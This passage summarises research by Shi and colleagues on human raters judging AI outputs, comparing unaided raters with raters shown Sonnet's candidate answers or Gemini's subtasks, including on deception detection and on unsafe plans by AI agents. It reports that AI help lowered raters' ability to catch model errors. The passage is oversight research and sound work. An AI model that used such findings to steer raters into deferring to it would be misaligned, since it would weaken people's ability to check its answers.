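Both designs were meant to leave the rater something to decide, but in practice they left little. Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks in one of the eight datasets. In the dataset on deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They probably found the same wrong answer convincing themselves, since they didn't know which answer Sonnet ranked first and so couldn't defer to its ranking.

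| | Overall accuracy | Right when the model alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters | 62.5% | 36–37% |
| Three candidates from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because raters with help did better on items the model already got right and worse on those it got wrong. Unaided raters could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all items, compared with about 7% for raters given three candidates. On detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, raters were 89.7% accurate without help, 81.2% with candidates and 84.9% with subtasks. Shi and colleagues note that comparing the conditions doesn't prove that the help caused these differences.

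Of the forms of help in these studies, showing raters evidence without a verdict did the most to preserve their own judgement while still being useful. Shi's team didn't test it, however, and it suits checking facts better than detecting deception, where there may be no web page to quote. Raters who work without help are more independent still, but then someone has to decide when to believe them instead of the model.

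Choosing between the model's answer and the raters' was difficult. Always picking the right side would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules based on how confident the model and the raters were. Even the best rule for each combination of dataset, model and method was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the model and the raters alone. A similar rule had worked in the DeepMind study because the fact-checker's confidence was a good indicator of when it was wrong.

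Another option, which the researchers didn't test, is to send disagreements to an expert. Only the unaided raters were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so the expert would have to settle at least 28% of all items. She would improve on Sonnet if she chose correctly in more than 55% of those cases (15.5 ÷ 28.2). That should be easy for an expert, but reviewing over a quarter of the items would take a lot of her time, and she would never see the errors that the raters and the model share.
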